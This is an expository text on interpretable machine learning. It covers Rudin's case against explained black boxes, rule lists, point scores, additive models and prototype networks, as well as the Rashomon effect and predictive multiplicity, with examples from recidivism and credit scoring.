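Marks and colleagues had to analyze a language model's internals to learn that their biography classifier relied on gender. A designer can try to avoid that work by restricting a classifier, before training, to a form that people can read. Researchers call such a classifier an interpretable model. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

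### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched a black box everywhere, it would be a readable model that made the same decisions, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the classifier in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that their explanation is wrong.

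A surrogate model can match a classifier's scores while relying on different features from the classifier. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that a linear imitation could give weight to race just because race is correlated with age and criminal record. This criticism doesn't apply to the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica counted directly.

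Complicated scores are also more prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Judges then have to combine the score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and some may not know that the score excludes those facts.

Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how well interpretable models did on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that a company can't easily charge for a model that fits on a card.

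### Rule lists and point scores

In a rule list, the first rule that applies to a case decides its class. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
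4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list has about the same error rates as COMPAS. To find it, CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if that lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. CORELS proves that no other list scores better under this formula, and the proof took under a minute on these data.

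A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 1)), the same S-shaped function as in the credit card rule. Someone released at 22 after three arrests, none under a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73%. At 25 the same person would have one point and a risk of 50%. A clerk can check the result by hand, even though a computer chose the items and the points.

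### Additive models

Points jump at a cut-off, so a person's risk can change sharply on a birthday. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The explainable boosting machine is a popular version. Like Rotterdam's model, it uses boosted trees, but each tree may use only one feature. The program cycles through the features many times, adding a small tree for each. It then adds up all the trees for balance to get one curve, all the trees for late payments to get another, and so on. Finally, it looks for pairs of features that interact and adds a table for each pair it selects.

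Suppose a bank's model starts at −2 and adds 1.1 for a balance of $1,800, 0.5 for one late payment, and 0.3 for that combination. The total is −0.1, which means a 47.5% risk of default. If the model adds −0.4 for no late payments and −0.1 for combining that with the same balance, the customer's total without the late payment would have been −1.4, a risk of about 20%. The customer can therefore see exactly how much the late payment raised the predicted risk, which the Shapley values in the earlier and/or example could not show.

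Rich Caruana and others found a serious fault this way in 2015. Their additive model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and its term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors could explain that hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would therefore have endangered these patients. Because the term stood alone, the researchers could edit it. Editing a term after training leaves the other terms unchanged, while deleting the feature and retraining could let the other terms take over its influence.

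When no single simple rule fits all cases, designers can use several. In *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026) train several simple models, each for the cases near a different typical case. If a case falls between two models that disagree, the researchers would report the ambiguity and let the user decide.

### Readable steps inside image networks

A rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so designers of image classifiers try to make an intermediate step readable. One way is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and others described in 2020. It is the type of network that *CB-SLICE* examined, with named concepts between the image and the class:

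image → (webbed feet 0.9, hooked beak 0.1, …) → "water bird".

If a birdwatcher can see that the feet aren't webbed, they can change the "webbed feet" score from 0.9 to 0 and have the model classify the bird again. But the step from the image to the concepts is still an ordinary network. The concept scores can also carry hidden information. Suppose the network gives "webbed feet" 0.91 when water is behind the bird and 0.89 when it isn't. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the next step could use the difference to detect the background. Researchers have since found similar leaks in trained models.

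Rudin favours prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the network uses that sum to classify the picture, so the explanation is not reconstructed afterwards. However, earlier layers of the network compute the similarities, so a reader can see which two heads matched but not why.

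### Many models fit the same data

Rudin's proposal depends on accurate interpretable models existing. The main argument that they often do comes from Breiman's observation in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation implies that a different set of features matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same events differently.

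*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in loan data from the credit scoring company FICO. The last three columns give the increase in each model's loss when the researchers scrambled one feature.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
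| Support vector machine with a kernel | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The accuracies varied by two to three points between test samples, so these models are practically tied. Yet the share of the credit limit in use is the most important variable in one of them and has no effect in another.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

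{ f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + θ },

where θ is the loss we are willing to accept, such as one percentage point of error. If this set is large, it probably contains some simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this precise under certain assumptions. Suppose every complex model has a simple one that classifies at least 99% of cases the same way. Now take a good complex model, and suppose that every model this close to it is good too. The simple one nearby must then be good. If the Rashomon set has room for 50 such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it contains at least 50 good simple models.

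The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption, because a simple model that differs from the best one on 1% of cases can't be more than one percentage point less accurate. That assumption fails in the earlier example of a class defined by having exactly one of two features, where every linear rule misclassifies at least a quarter of cases.

### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova and colleagues argue that simple models do well on data about people because the labels are noisy. For example, whether someone commits another crime depends partly on events that the features don't record.

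Suppose a complex rule is wrong about 5% of cases and a simple one about 7%. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the error rates to 23% and 24.2%, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 1.2. The uncertainty in an error rate measured on 1,000 cases also nearly doubles, from about 0.7 points to 1.3. An analyst would now struggle to see a difference that was easy to see before the labels were flipped.

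Noise also makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler type of model. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the standard method for choosing the depth of a decision tree picked shallower trees. They also found, in 19 datasets, that simpler types of model contain a larger share of good models, which makes a good one easier to find.

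Simple models match complex ones on noisy data because the noise limits both. An interpretable model that matches the best black box at predicting crime may therefore still be wrong about a third of the people it classifies.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Breiman thought that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors, and that the loss of accuracy is large. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

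| Task | Error of a forest | Error of a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

The pattern fits the argument about noise. The forest hardly helps with diabetes, where even the better method makes many mistakes, but helps a lot with letters and digits, which people rarely find ambiguous. Rudin and colleagues add that older programs, including the one Breiman used, rarely find the best trees. On the FICO data, a modern program took eight seconds to find a tree with seven end points and an accuracy of about 72%.

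Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result on ten randomly chosen datasets. He measured how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class the old method achieved:

(error of guessing − error of linear method) / (error of guessing − error of best method).

The score was at least 85% every time. But on one image dataset, a score of 91% meant an error rate of 8.3% instead of 1.4%, or 69 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. Hand replies that drift and bad labels can wipe out small differences like these.

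Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and others tested seven kinds of additive model against seven widely used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with boosted trees. The researchers trained boosted trees and a point score and tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019. The trees were right 70.7% of the time and the point score 70.0%, giving equal weight to people who returned and people who didn't. The trees had led by 2.3 points on the training data, so most of their advantage did not carry over to new people. Both models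 were required to raise their risk estimate whenever a risk factor got worse, and trees without this restriction might have done better.

Opaque models for tabular data are improving too. In 2025, TabPFN, a network that Noah Hollmann and others trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned boosted trees on average on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. That average doesn't show how large the accuracy gap between opaque and readable models is for loans or crime, where noise limits every method, but it is a reason to measure the gap for each task rather than assume it is zero.

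The accuracy gap is usually larger for images and text. Rudin and colleagues recommend neural networks for such data, and they allow exceptions to their rule when no practical interpretable model exists or when nobody needs a reason. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they come from. Koh's concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays about as well as an ordinary network but misclassified more birds.

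### Equal models that disagree about people

The Rashomon effect also has a cost. If many models are equally accurate, they may classify the same person differently. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They illustrate it with the "exactly one of two features" problem and 100 people. Each of these four linear rules is wrong about 25 people, and no linear rule does better:

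| Group (25 people each) | Correct class | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Only A | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Only B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Both features | no | yes | no | no | no |

Any two of the rules disagree about 50 people, and everyone's class depends on which rule the institution picks. Marx and colleagues measure this disagreement by ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whom at least one competing model would classify differently from the chosen model, which is 100% here. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose class would change if the institution switched to any one competing model, which is 50% here.

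Two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 10% for two models with 5% error each, and 66% for two with 33% error each. Noise in the data makes it easier for a simple model to match a complex one, but it also raises the limit on how often the two can disagree.

Marx and colleagues computed both measures for linear models on eight sets of American crime data, counting every model within one percentage point of the lowest error. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For arrest predictions in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. For violent crime, the choice of model affected predictions for 73% of African-American defendants and 37% of white defendants. Choosing by fairness didn't single out one model either, since 102 models for the COMPAS arrest data were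 nearly tied on fairness as well as error.

Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They collected 78 point scores with similar accuracy and fairness but very different weights, and two scores picked at random agreed, on average, on about 91% of people. But at least one of the 78 scores disagreed with the others for about 30% of people, which is closer to the COMPAS figure. A wider search might have found more conflicts. When Marx and colleagues looked only at 1,100 models from a standard program, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%.

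Neural networks can disagree purely by chance. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. Hardly any of the copies differed in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Yet the share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Copies of larger networks disagreed less when those networks were also more accurate.

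Models that do equally well on test data can also behave differently after deployment. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many such models. They found this in systems for medical images, health records and language, where changing only the random seed could greatly alter a model's behaviour.

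A readable model makes this arbitrariness easier to see but doesn't remove it. Someone flagged by Rudin's rule list can learn exactly which rule applied. But if an equally accurate list would have cleared them, the rule doesn't explain why the institution used this list instead. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of this problem as a "crisis of justifiability".

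When the networks disagree, Lockfisch and colleagues would send the case to a doctor, which helps unless all the networks make the same mistake. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, because they think doubt should favour the accused. Compared with using a single point score, this cut the share of non-returners wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returners missed from 17% to 31%. Taking the lowest score has much the same effect as raising the threshold, so some of the benefit probably comes from offsetting a mismatch in base rates, similar to the one in Amsterdam. In the prison data, 55% of the training cases had returned to prison, against 29% of the test cases.

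### Do people find more faults in a readable model?

The doctors in Caruana's study recognised the asthma term as dangerous, and Rudin had a similar experience when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. Switching algorithms on the same data changed the results by at most 1%, but reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about the data. Correcting these improved the predictions considerably.

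Controlled experiments are less encouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) ran a series in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. All of them saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

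These results may differ because Caruana's doctors examined a whole rule and knew the subject, while the participants judged one apartment at a time. A readable model may therefore help an auditor before a system goes into use more than it helps a caseworker working through many files.

Readers can also lose track when a model has too many terms. Rudin cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. The five-item score fits within that limit, but an additive model with 15 features has 15 curves and up to 105 pairwise terms. Correlated features can also still share credit arbitrarily, as age and experience did in the wage model.

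Other faults lie outside the rule. A short rule list trained on the American health data would still have predicted cost instead of need, and its rules would have looked sensible, since sicker patients tend to cost more. A readable rule also doesn't show whether the cases have changed since training. Amsterdam's Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and it still failed its pilot.

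The current version of RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, a type of model that a statistician can read, although prisoners and staff usually don't see its weights. Among people released in 2019, it missed 84% of those who returned to prison. That figure can't be calculated from the weights alone, so Singh and Castillo had to find out what happened to each person over the next five years, using a labelling program that needed several rounds of correction by legal researchers.
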